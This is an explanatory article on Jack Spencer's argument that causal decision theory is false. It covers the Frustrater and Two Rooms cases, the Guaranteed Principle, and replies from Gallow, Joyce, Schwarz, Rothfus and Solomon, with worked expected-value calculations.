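# Jack Spencer's Argument against Causal Decision Theory, and the Replies

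## Causal decision theory and the case of the Frustrater

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever her choice cannot influence. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the option she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. These two leading theories usually recommend the same option, so philosophers compare them using invented cases, many of which involve someone who has already predicted what the agent will do.

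In *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021), Jack Spencer argues that CDT is false. He starts from a case called The Frustrater, which he and Ian Wells published in 2019. In it, an agent who follows CDT passes up a guaranteed $40 for a box that is almost certainly empty, because of how CDT assigns values to options.

### Two ways to value an option

An agent facing a decision has a set of options and is unsure what the world is like. Her credences are her degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities. When money is at stake in the cases below, she cares only about money and values each extra dollar as much as the last.

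She also needs a view about how the outcome depends on her choice. A dependency hypothesis, a notion Spencer takes from David Lewis, is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she now chooses. Suppose she must take one of two closed boxes. One dependency hypothesis is that the left box would give her $100 and the right box nothing, and another is the reverse. She can be uncertain which is true, but she cannot make either true.

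Let C stand for her credences, and let V(a & k) be the value of taking option a when hypothesis k is true. Each option then has two expected values:

V(a) = Σₖ C(k | a) × V(a & k)

U(a) = Σₖ C(k) × V(a & k)

The V-value and U-value of an option a differ only in how they weight each hypothesis. V-value uses the probability the agent would give the hypothesis if she learned that she had chosen a, while U-value uses the probability she gives it now. Evidentialists maximise V-value, and orthodox causalists maximise U-value.

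The two come apart in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in 1969. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, gives a version with small sums. There are two boxes, L (for "less") and M (for "more"), and the agent may take one. If a predictor foresaw that she would take L, then L holds $100 and M holds $110. If the predictor foresaw M, then L holds nothing and M holds $10. The predictions are 90% reliable, and nothing she does now affects the contents. The V-values are:

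V(L) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

V(M) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20

To calculate the U-values, let p be her present credence that the predictor predicted L. Then U(L) = 100p, while U(M) = 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10. M's U-value is $10 higher whatever p is, because M holds $10 more than L under either prediction. So EDT favours L and CDT favours M.

Gallow sides with the causalists here and uses a story to show why. The agent is playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who has looked inside the boxes and begs her to take M. An evidentialist refuses, and also refuses to let Oliver tell her what he saw, because she knows she would then take M, which she values at $20. She would even let the producers take $60 from Oliver to keep him quiet, because $90 − $60 is still more than $20.

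Evidentialists reply with the "why ain'cha rich?" argument that people who take L average $90 and people who take M average $20. The gap is far larger in the classic version of the problem, where the agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor foresaw that she would take it alone. Taking both boxes corresponds to taking M. In his review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 55% took a stand on the case, and about 60% of those would take both boxes.

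Causalists reply that the comparison is unfair. As Spencer and Wells put it in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), people who take one box nearly always choose in a room with over a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always choose in a room with a thousand. The one-boxers end up richer because their rooms have more money in them, and they would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes.

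### Decisions that undermine themselves

In some decisions, unlike Newcomb's problem, which option has the higher U-value depends on the agent's forecast of her own choice. The standard example is Death in Damascus, from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper that is one of the founding papers of CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in tomorrow.

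If living has a value of 100 and dying a value of 0, the U-value of fleeing to Aleppo is 100 times the man's credence that the book has him in Damascus, and the U-value of staying is 100 times his credence that it has him in Aleppo. Suppose he is 70% confident that the entry is Damascus. Fleeing then has a U-value of 70 and staying has a U-value of 30, so he starts to pack. But packing is evidence that he will be in Aleppo tomorrow, and therefore that Death foresaw Aleppo. As he takes this evidence into account, staying comes to have the higher U-value, so he unpacks, which is evidence that Death foresaw Damascus. This is an example of decision instability, in which CDT's advice changes as the agent grows more confident of what she will choose.

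Many causalists take the instability as a sign that the man stopped deliberating too early. In dynamic deliberation, which Brian Skyrms developed in the 1980s and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later took up, an agent treats her own leanings as evidence. Toby Solomon (2025) sets out the steps in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. The agent calculates the U-values from her current credences, raises her credence that she will take whichever option has the higher U-value, revises her beliefs about the prediction to match, and repeats the process until nothing changes. In Death in Damascus, she stops when she thinks herself as likely to stay as to go, thinks Death as likely to be in one city as in the other, and gives both options a U-value of 50. Brad Armendt (2019) justifies this procedure in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* on the grounds that a rational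 choice should rest on all of the agent's relevant beliefs at the time she makes it, including beliefs about what she is about to do.

Only some causalists make this procedure part of the theory. On orthodox CDT, an option is permissible at a time if it maximises U-value by the agent's credences at that time, whereas on the deliberational version only the U-values at the resting point count. Gallow draws this distinction in a comment on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021). Schwarz thinks it obvious that the credences that matter are those the agent has when she finally acts.

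Causalists answered an earlier wave of counterexamples by attending to the agent's changing beliefs. In one, by Andy Egan, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and expects that she would hit, but she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Egan objected that CDT endorses shooting, which seems plainly irrational. Armendt replies that CDT endorses shooting only by the credences Mary has before she inclines towards it. Once she does, she has reason to think that she has the lesion and will miss, and by those new credences CDT endorses not shooting. Armendt concludes that Egan took advice that was right for Mary's earlier beliefs and applied it to her later ones.

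### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells devised a case to which this kind of answer does not apply. An agent may take one of two opaque boxes, A and B, or an envelope containing $40. Yesterday the Frustrater, a reliable predictor who seeks to frustrate her, put a total of $100 in the boxes. If he predicted that she would take one box, he put all the money in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. She knows all of this.

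| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells hold that she is rationally required to take the envelope, which EDT also implies. With a near-perfect predictor, the V-value of each box is close to zero. Even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, with his errors split evenly between the other two predictions, each box has a V-value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.5.

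CDT, by contrast, never recommends the envelope, and the proof takes a few lines. Let a, b and e be the agent's credences that he predicted A, B and the envelope, so that a + b + e = 1. Then:

U(A) = 100b + 50e

U(B) = 100a + 50e

U(A) + U(B) = 100(a + b + e) = 100

The U-values of the two boxes sum to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more, while the envelope's is fixed at 40. For instance, if a is 0.6 and the other two credences are 0.2 each, A has a U-value of 30 and B has a U-value of 70. Changing the credences can change which box has the higher U-value, but the envelope never has the highest of the three.

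That is why dynamic deliberation does not help. When the agent leans towards A, B looks better, and the reverse, as with the two cities. But leaning towards the envelope makes her more confident that the Frustrater predicted it, and if she is sure of taking it, she should believe that each box holds $50. Either box then looks $10 better than the envelope. Solomon, who defends causalists against the case, concedes that the procedure reduces her credence in taking the envelope to zero. She ends up evenly divided between A and B, with each box scoring 50.

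Her valuation of each box at $50 is odd, because she is certain that she will take one of them and that the one she takes will very probably be empty. Schwarz finds the same mismatch between valuation and foreseeable outcome in Death in Damascus. Skyrms's model gives the undecided man a value halfway between life and death, but if Death can foresee how the indecision will end, the man is sure to die. The causalist can answer that neither box is worth less than $50 by the agent's present credences, since she does not know which one she will take. That is correct, but she will still very probably get nothing.

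Spencer and Wells stipulate that the agent cannot randomise, or that the Frustrater detects and punishes the attempt. Otherwise she could toss a coin that he could not foresee, let it choose her box, and expect $50 however he had divided the money. The same structure can arise without an uncanny predictor. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which one is faster varies from day to day. If she believes that other commuters think as she does, her choosing a highway is evidence that the other one is clear.

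### Why the case settled nothing

The Frustrater comes from a paper that defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it is not meant to support evidential decision theory. Spencer and Wells accept that an agent should maximise U-value whenever she can be guided by it. On their account, she can be guided only if she can know which option she will choose while also knowing that it maximises U-value. This is possible in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes still maximises U-value once she is sure she will do it, but not in The Frustrater, where any option she is sure of choosing has a lower U-value than some other option.

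Spencer and Wells also compare the earnings of different choosers in a companion case, The Semi-Frustrater. The agent presses one of two buttons and receives the contents of the box wired to it. One box holds $100 and the other nothing. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor, who tries to leave her with the empty box, foresees right-handed presses 90% of the time and left-handed ones only half the time. People who use the left hand end up richer, and Spencer and Wells attribute this to wiser choices, since the room always contains $105. One can reason similarly about The Frustrater, where the room always contains $140, so the people who leave with $40 did not simply have the luck of a richer room than the people who leave with nothing. A causalist might still point out that the boxes are filled differently for the two groups. Spencer's review removes that difference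 with a variant in which a predictor who foresees that the agent will take the envelope tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets the whole $100. Everyone then faces one full box, one empty box and an envelope, and those who take the envelope still do far better on average.

Many causalists remain unpersuaded. The fullest response came from Joyce, in a chapter of the 2018 collection that Spencer was reviewing. Joyce holds that a rational agent must deliberate to equilibrium before she acts, and that CDT never misleads an agent who has done so. According to Solomon, Joyce treats The Frustrater as equivalent to an earlier case of Arif Ahmed's, in which the man in Damascus can also choose his city by tossing a coin, and Death cannot predict how it will land. The coin, which corresponds to the envelope, seems worth paying for, but CDT forbids paying for it.

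In his review of *Newcomb's Problem*, Gallow sets out how Joyce deals with such cases. The agent deliberates until she is indifferent between the two risky options and certain not to take the safe one. She then "picks" one of the two, which in Joyce's technical sense means that an arational process, insensitive to differences in value, settles the matter, as it would for someone choosing between identical tins in a shop. Joyce suggests that this seems wrong because people confuse a choice among three options with a choice between the safe option and a later pick between the other two. In the second situation CDT favours the safe option, because the agent cannot make the later pick now and must treat it as a future event, which she expects to go badly. Spencer and Wells had already noticed that, in their own case, CDT recommends keeping the envelope if the agent first decides whether to rule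 it out and only then chooses between the boxes. They reply that this is a different decision problem and that the original counterexample stands.

Gallow, who calls himself a "lapsed causal decision theorist", wanted to be convinced by Joyce but was not. Gallow argues that in both situations, rational deliberation either hands control to a picking process biased towards the bad outcome or does not, and the picking comes after deliberation ends. If an agent should look ahead and avoid the pick when it belongs to a separate, later decision, it is hard to see why she should ignore the same prospect when the pick follows immediately. Joyce can correctly answer that A and B are options in the three-way choice and "picking" is not, but this restates the rule that the critics dispute.

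By this stage, critics trusted the intuition that one should take the envelope, and some rejected CDT on that basis alone. Causalists, who had long since learned to resist the pull of the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, regarded the new intuition with what Spencer calls "a mixture of suspicion and opposition". In his 2021 paper, he tries to get past this impasse by using a general rule about preference, which he names the Guaranteed Principle, to argue for taking the envelope.

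## Spencer's argument from the Guaranteed Principle

Spencer asks which decisions an agent would rather face. A decision guarantees $n if there is a particular option that the agent knows would yield $n if she chose it. A decision forces $n if she knows that every option would yield $n. The Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent always strictly prefers facing a decision that guarantees $n to facing one that forces a smaller sum.

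In The Frustrater, at least one box contains $50 or more, whatever the prediction was. But the agent does not know which box it is, so the decision guarantees her only the $40 that she knows is in the envelope.

### How Spencer derives the principle

Suppose, using the sums from the case, that an agent's only option is to take an envelope containing $40. She strictly prefers this decision to one whose only option is $35, because more money is better. Now suppose we add two boxes to the $40 decision and change nothing else. She can still take the envelope, and a rational agent never strictly prefers having fewer options, so she likes the enlarged decision at least as much as the original. Preference is transitive, so she strictly prefers the enlarged decision to the $35 one. The same reasoning works for any two sums and any added options.

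Spencer represents a decision by the agent's credences, the values she places on outcomes, her options and the dependency hypotheses. The enlarged decision differs from the original only in its options, so her beliefs about what is in the boxes stay the same.

Spencer also assumes that the agent cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and knows that her values will not change and that she will not lose information. Without these assumptions, she could have good reason to restrict herself. Someone who expected to develop a taste for gambling, or to forget which container was the envelope, might pay to have the boxes taken away. Three other, more technical assumptions rule out unbounded utilities, uncertainty about who one is or what time it is, and credences that are not conglomerable. (Credences are conglomerable if, for any set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, the agent's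 credence in a proposition lies within the range of her credences in it conditional on each possibility.) The Frustrater, as Spencer describes it, raises none of these complications.

The principle covers only perfectly rational agents, who fully expect to choose well. Spencer imagines having a lesion that makes him pick one of the worst options whenever a decision guarantees $n. If the worst option is terrible, he should prefer a decision that forces him to take a smaller sum, because it keeps him from picking the terrible option.

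People who take one box in Newcomb's problem might have another reason to reject the principle, since it resembles causal dominance reasoning, which they already reject. In that reasoning, an agent prefers whatever does better under every hypothesis about things she cannot influence. Spencer accepts this limit on his argument because his target is CDT, and causalists cannot object on those grounds.

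### Two Rooms

Spencer applies the principle to a case he calls Two Rooms. An agent must enter one of two rooms, and she knows what each involves. In Room #1 she receives $35, and in Room #2 she faces The Frustrater. The Frustrater filled the boxes yesterday, based on a prediction of what she would take if she entered Room #2, so their contents are already settled when she picks a room.

Room #1 forces $35 and Room #2 guarantees $40. By the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers Room #2. Spencer then considers an agent who embodies CDT, which means that she knows she always chooses an option that CDT recommends. His argument has two premises:

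P1. If CDT is true, an agent who embodies it strictly prefers Room #2 to Room #1.

P2. An agent who embodies CDT strictly prefers Room #1 to Room #2.

Suppose CDT is true. By P1, the agent strictly prefers Room #2 to Room #1, and by P2 she strictly prefers Room #1 to Room #2. Nobody can strictly prefer each of two things to the other, so CDT is false. The inference is valid, so a causalist has to reject one of the premises.

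P1 rests on the Guaranteed Principle, which applies to rational agents. Someone could embody CDT but be irrational in some other way, for instance in how she forms beliefs, and the principle would not cover her. This does not undermine the argument, because Spencer can run it on an agent who is rational in every respect. The principle covers her, and if CDT is true, she embodies it, so P2 applies to her as well.

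### Why an agent who follows CDT takes the $35

P2 is a claim about what CDT's own calculations yield, so Spencer supports it by doing them. The U-value of entering Room #1 is 35. To value Room #2, the agent has to predict what she will do there. She knows that CDT never recommends the envelope, so she is certain that she will take A or B, though she may not know which. Call a box "full" if it holds the whole $100, and "split" the case in which each box holds $50. Then:

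U(Room #2) = C(A full) × C(takes A | enters Room #2 and A full) × 100
+ C(B full) × C(takes B | enters Room #2 and B full) × 100
+ C(split) × 50

In calculating U-value, the agent always weights each hypothesis about the boxes by her unconditional credence in it. But within each hypothesis, she weights each of her possible later choices by her credence in that choice conditional on the hypothesis. If A is full, the Frustrater predicted that she would take B, and since he is reliable, she will probably take B. Likewise, if B is full, she will probably take A.

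Suppose she thinks the Frustrater is almost perfect. She is then virtually certain that one box is full and that she will take the other, so the U-value of Room #2 is about 0.

Spencer also gives an example with a less reliable predictor. The agent has credence 0.4 that A is full, 0.4 that B is full and 0.2 that the money is split. If one box is full, she thinks she has a 0.2 chance of taking it. Then:

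U(Room #2) = 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 8 + 8 + 10 = 26

This is still less than $35. If she is sure that the money is not split, the value of Room #2 is $100 times her chance of finding the full box. She then prefers Room #1 whenever she thinks the Frustrater is more than 65% likely to be right, so P2 does not depend on an uncanny predictor.

Once she is inside Room #2, she values the boxes differently. If she thinks A and B are equally likely to be full, each has a U-value of 50, although nobody has moved any money. Solomon points out that her values change because CDT values an action differently depending on whether it is a present option or a possible future event. Causalists ignore the evidence that choosing a present option would give about things it cannot affect, but they treat a future choice as an uncertain fact about the world and use all their evidence to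 predict its results. Gerard Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, calls this an "awkward discrepancy".

An agent can often sensibly treat their own later conduct as something to predict. Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* discusses Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write a review and knows that if he accepts, he will never finish it. He rationally declines because he cannot now control his future motivation.

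The discrepancy can also make a room look better than anything in it. In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz describes a case called Middle Knowledge, in which the left door leads to $7 and the right door leads to a black box and a white box. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever box she thinks the agent would take and nothing in the other. Because the agent has no idea which box that is, going right and taking the black box is worth $5 to the agent, as is going right and taking the white one. But simply going right is worth almost $10, because whichever box the agent ended up taking would very probably contain the money. In Two Rooms, where the predictor is hostile, the same calculation makes the room worth less than either box.

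Spencer holds that the agent can choose only a room at the outset. If "enter Room #2 and take A" were a single option at that point, the conflict with the principle might disappear.

### A complication about imaging

Some causalists calculate expected value by imaging. To image on an option, they consider each way the world might actually be, ask what would happen there if the agent took the option, and shift the credence to that outcome. Entering Room #2 raises a difficulty because it leaves open what the agent does next. If she is in fact going to enter Room #1, it is unclear which box she would have taken in Room #2.

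If we set time travel aside, then on Lewis's view the shifted credence goes to boxes A and B in proportion to the agent's original credences, and the calculations above still hold. An editor pointed out to Spencer that one could instead hold that the shifted credence goes equally to both boxes, whatever her original credences were.

Suppose that the Frustrater is almost perfect, and let x be the agent's credence that she will enter Room #2. Imaging leaves that credence where it is, and those possibilities add almost nothing to the room's utility, because in nearly all of them she takes an empty box. The rival rule divides the other 1 − x equally between the boxes, for an average of $50. So U(Room #2) ≈ 50(1 − x), which falls as she becomes more confident that she will enter Room #2. It is above Room #1's utility of 35 when x is less than 0.3 and below it when x is greater. At x = 0.3 she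 is indifferent between the rooms.

P2 as stated is then no longer established, but Spencer's argument still works if the agent is indifferent. By the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers Room #2, so an indifferent agent also violates it.

There is also reason to doubt the equal division. The Frustrater predicted what the agent would do if she entered Room #2, and his reliability about that does not depend on her entering. If A is full, she would probably have taken B, and a rule that gives A and B equal weight ignores this. A causalist could answer that there may be no fact about which box she would have taken. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, causal theories differ over this kind of question. The earliest assume that it is always determinate what would result from each option, while those of Jordan Howard Sobel and James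 Joyce allow even the chances of the results to be indeterminate. But if there is no fact about which box she would have taken, it is hard to see how the Frustrater could reliably predict it.

### Where Spencer locates the mistake

Spencer does not think it irrational for an agent who embodies CDT to prefer Room #1. Such an agent almost always gets nothing from The Frustrater, and $35 is better than nothing. Like the person with the lesion, she knows she is disposed to choose badly in Room #2 and protects herself by staying out. In Spencer's view, her mistake is having that disposition, which comes from embodying CDT.

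Schwarz, who defends CDT, takes a similar view of a related case from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. An agent can pay 20 cents in advance to avoid being offered boxes that a predictor has stocked to her disadvantage. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz writes that paying seems fine if she knows she is inclined to "stupidly" buy a box when offered one. But he denies that the best form of CDT recommends buying one.

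The comparison with the lesion also blocks an easy reply to P1. A causalist might say that the Guaranteed Principle does not apply to this agent, since it has an exception for anyone who expects to choose badly. But she expects only to follow CDT. If following CDT in Room #2 is choosing badly, then CDT is false, and if it is choosing well, the exception does not cover her. Spencer's rational agent does not need to guard against her own choice. She fully expects to take the envelope in Room #2, so she prefers that room.

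### Can extra options make a decision worse?

A causalist who accepts P2 can still question the assumption that a rational agent never strictly prefers fewer options. The assumption is attractive because an agent can ignore any option she does not want. The statistician Leonard Savage argued similarly that free information never hurts, since a person is "free to ignore the observation". Gregory Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses cases in which free information does hurt, because other people respond to someone's having it. In a game devised by Martin Osborne, two players who are equally ignorant of the circumstances each receive 2. If one learns the circumstances and the other knows this, the other changes strategy and the informed player receives at most 1.5. An extra option could similarly do harm if a predictor offered worse prospects to people who had it.

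Schwarz describes such a case in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021). An opaque box contains $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. She can take that box alone, take it with an empty transparent box, or toss a fair coin to choose between the two. The predictor infallibly foresees which of these three options she will choose, but cannot foresee how the coin will land. Before she sees what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. If she bets that he did, she wins $25 or loses $75, and if she bets that he did not, she wins $75 or loses $25.

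If she makes the two choices separately, the version of CDT that Schwarz favours tells her to take one box and bet that the prediction was right, which earns her $125. If she must instead choose a complete plan at the start, she cannot settle on that one. Were she confident of taking one box, she would expect the opaque box to be full, so taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would look better, at $175. The only plan she can rationally settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. The opaque box is then as likely to be empty as full, and she averages $75.

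So the agent with more control does worse. Whatever the opaque box contains, her plan does at least as well as the two separate choices would, but her extra control makes it likely that the box's contents are worse. Schwarz calls this kind of situation "clearly unusual".

His explanation does not carry over to Two Rooms. The Frustrater filled the boxes yesterday, so they hold the same sums whichever room the agent enters. Spencer's derivation also compares decisions in which the agent has the same credences about the boxes, whereas Schwarz's two agents have different credences about theirs. Most importantly, the envelope holds $40 whatever the Frustrater predicted, so bad cards cannot reduce its value. Schwarz's planner also has a safe plan, since taking one box and betting against the predictor pays $75 in every case. The plan she settles on is worth $75 on average, so she has no reason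 to prefer a decision that forces less. Schwarz's example counts against the idea that more control is always better, but it does not violate the Guaranteed Principle.

Another of Schwarz's examples, from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, is more useful to a causalist. An agent will take either a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to check for rain. If a reliable predictor predicted that she would look, the black box contains $1 and the white box nothing. Otherwise the white box contains $2 and the black box nothing. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor predicted this and will take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by her present credences. So according to CDT she should not look, even though looking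 is free and doesn't affect what is in the boxes. As in Two Rooms, the harm comes from her own later choice.

This example gives causalists only a limited precedent, because it concerns a free observation and neither box contains a sum the agent knows in advance. The advice also comes from CDT itself, so a critic could treat it as further evidence against the theory. To reject the Guaranteed Principle, a causalist has to hold that an agent who chooses flawlessly can be worse off for having two boxes she is free to leave alone, even when she knows the envelope beside them contains $40.

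## How defenders of causal decision theory reply

A causalist can accept P2, the claim that an agent who embodies CDT would rather have the $35 than face The Frustrater, and argue that rational agents sometimes have this preference because they cannot control what they will do later. Or she can deny P2 by changing either how an agent values her future choices or what the agent would take in Room #2.

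### Earlier and later selves

Gallow defends causalists who predictably lose money in a case he calls Utility Cycle. Three boxes form a cycle that runs from A to B to C and back to A. The box that a predictor expects the agent to end up with is empty, the next box in the cycle holds $100, and the remaining one holds a bill for $100. The predictor is right 80% of the time and divides his errors evenly, so agents break even on average whichever box they end up with.

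The agent names a box and an assistant fetches it. Suppose she names A. The assistant then offers to fetch B instead for $60, but will not fetch C. There is now only a 10% chance that the predictor expected C. If he did, B is $200 worse than A, and otherwise B is $100 better. According to CDT, B is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = $70 more than A, however confident she is that she will switch. So she pays the $60, and on average she loses $60.

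Knowing about the offer in advance does not help her, because whichever box she names, the assistant will offer the next one in the cycle for $60, and she will accept. She could have named that box at the start and kept it for free. Someone who always refused to switch would break even with the same boxes in front of them, so the usual defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers are presented with more money, does not apply.

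Gallow rejects orthodox CDT, but he accepts the weaker rule that leads to this loss, which says that if one of two options would have the higher utility whichever the agent chose, she must take it. He therefore defends paying. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by grazing another animal, and together they ruin the pasture, though none of them has been irrational. Gallow thinks that an agent who cannot bind her future self is like a series of separate people. At the start, if she thinks all three predictions equally likely, switching seems worth nothing. Once C is unavailable, her later self has different credences and pays. He calls the result an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". He adds that evidentialists predictably lose money in other sequences, including one devised by Ian Wells. But a causalist who excuses her own losses in this way can no longer use Wells's case against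 them.

Schwarz was less comfortable when Gallow raised the case with him. Suppose the agent picks her first box at random and has not yet learned which it is. Schwarz thinks she should prefer not to pay. But if the predictor can foresee the random pick, she will prefer to pay as soon as she learns the result, whatever it is.

Spencer accepts this kind of defence for a similar case, which he calls Ahmed's Insurance. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone, and a $50 debt if he predicted that she would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75, and if she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

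| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

The second row guarantees her $25. But the predictor is 90% reliable, so whatever she takes, she will bet that he was right. If she starts out thinking the opaque box's two possible contents are equally likely, taking only that box is worth 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 125 = −$25, while taking both is worth −$15, so she takes both and is certain to lose $15.

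Spencer, following unpublished work by Arif Ahmed, treats this as a game between the agent's earlier and later selves. The first number in each cell is the value of the sequence calculated from the earlier self's credences. The second is its value calculated from the credences of the later self, who knows which boxes she took.

| | Later self bets "right" | Later self bets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
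| Earlier self takes the opaque box only | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, and the later self does better by betting "right", whatever the other self chooses. They end up with −15 each when they could have had 25 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Spencer thinks both choices are rational, so he does not reject CDT merely because someone can exploit its followers over time.

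He then draws up the same table for Two Rooms, for an agent who thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100.

| | Later self takes A | Later self takes B | Later self takes the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self enters Room #1 | 35, 35 | 35, 35 | 35, 35 |
| Earlier self enters Room #2 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |

The two selves agree about every sequence, and both value every sequence through Room #2 above $35, so no conflict between them could explain why the agent chooses Room #1. Gallow cites Spencer's paper in a footnote, but his defence concerns Utility Cycle, and he does not discuss Two Rooms.

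A causalist could object that this table leaves out the earlier self's worry. She values each box at $50, but she gets whichever box her later self takes, and that box is very probably empty. This explains her preference without any conflict between the selves, since both want the same money and have the same credences about where it is. If she could commit to A at the outset, she would give up the $35 and pay up to $15 more to do so, even though her later self might well take A anyway.

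### Choosing whole plans

If the agent could choose a whole sequence of actions at the outset, this oddity would disappear. Choosing Room #1 would be worth $35, and entering Room #2 and taking the envelope would be worth $40. For at least one of the boxes, entering Room #2 and taking that box would be worth $50 or more. An agent who embodied CDT would then prefer Room #2. Spencer works through this proposal but denies that such options exist, because at the outset the agent can only intend to take A and must choose later whether to take it.

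Some philosophers, such as Edward McClennen, defend extended options. But John Pollock argues that choosing plans by their expected value is incompatible with classical decision theory, so anyone who defends choosing plans this way must first show that the classical theory is wrong where the two conflict.

Rothfus proposes a plan-based version of CDT that removes the difference between how causalists value present and future acts. This version satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms. If the agent values taking a box later as she would value taking it now, Room #2 is worth more to her than $35.

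However, satisfying the principle in this way does not make her richer, and she still has the disposition to take a box, which was what Spencer objected to. If she still follows CDT once inside, she takes a box and almost always leaves with nothing, whereas the orthodox causalist gets $35.

Rothfus also shows that his version does not satisfy the principle in every case, so valuing present and future acts alike is not enough. The following case, which is not his, illustrates the difficulty. Room #1 pays $35. Room #2 contains an envelope with $40 and a closed box, which holds $50 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would enter Room #2 and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent is sure that she will enter Room #1. The box is therefore worth 0.1 × 50 = $5 by her present credences. If she did enter Room #2, she would become 90% confident that the box held $50,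 value it at $45 and take it instead of the envelope. So if she values Room #2 by what she expects to take there, it is worth $5 to her, and she chooses the $35.

In this case she values the box the same whether taking it is a present option or a future act. The violation arises because entering the room would change her beliefs about the box.

A planner could avoid the violation by counting every available plan, including ones she does not expect to carry out. Entering Room #2 for the envelope would then always be worth $40. But she would be choosing the room because of a plan she knows she will abandon. Professor Procrastinate would make the same mistake if he accepted the review because he could, in principle, finish it.

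Causalists have particular trouble sticking to plans. A plan to enter Room #2 and take A is as unstable as choosing A in The Frustrater.

An agent may have to abandon even a stable plan after the first step, as another of Schwarz's examples shows. She can press either, both or neither of two buttons, one after the other, and is certain that a predictor has foreseen what she will do. If he foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. At the start, the only stable plan is to press both, which pays $10. If she planned to press only the first, she would expect $12 but see that pressing neither would pay $15. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there is stable and pays $12. The version of CDT that tells her to choose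 the best stable option therefore tells her to abandon her plan to press both.

### Allowing for risk aversion

Solomon tries to show that a causalist can take the envelope in Room #2. If she would take it, the room is worth $40 to her and P2 is false. He argues that people favour the envelope because it is safe, and that a causalist who allows for risk aversion can favour it too.

He uses a theory developed by Lara Buchak. An agent starts with the worst outcome an option might have and adds the value of each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁ < x₂ < x₃:

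value = x₁ + r(P(at least x₂)) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(P(x₃)) × (x₃ − x₂)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that are not certain.

Buchak's theory permits a pattern of preferences that Maurice Allais made famous. In Solomon's version, many people prefer a guaranteed gain of 1 unit of value to a lottery with a 10% chance of 2 units, an 89% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of 2 to an 11% chance of 1. These preferences can't both maximize ordinary expected value. With r(p) = p², the first lottery is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, slightly less than the guaranteed 1. The 10% chance of 2 is worth 0.02, more than the 11% chance of 1, which is worth 0.0121.

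In The Frustrater, suppose the agent has credence 0.25 that he predicted A, 0.25 that he predicted B and 0.5 that he predicted the envelope. Each box then gives her a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100, so it is worth:

0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25

The envelope is worth 40, so she takes it. Her credences about the boxes are still unconditional, as causalists require.

But an agent who knows she follows this advice cannot keep those credences. If she is sure that she will take the envelope and the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, she should be 90% confident that he predicted it. Each box is then worth 0.95² × 50 + 0.05² × 50 = 45.25, so she prefers a box to the envelope.

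Solomon therefore also considers an agent who deliberates until her credences settle. With the same predictor and r, she ends up indifferent among all three options, with a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope and about 0.07 for each box. He concludes that taking the envelope can be rational and that rational agents are quite likely to do it.

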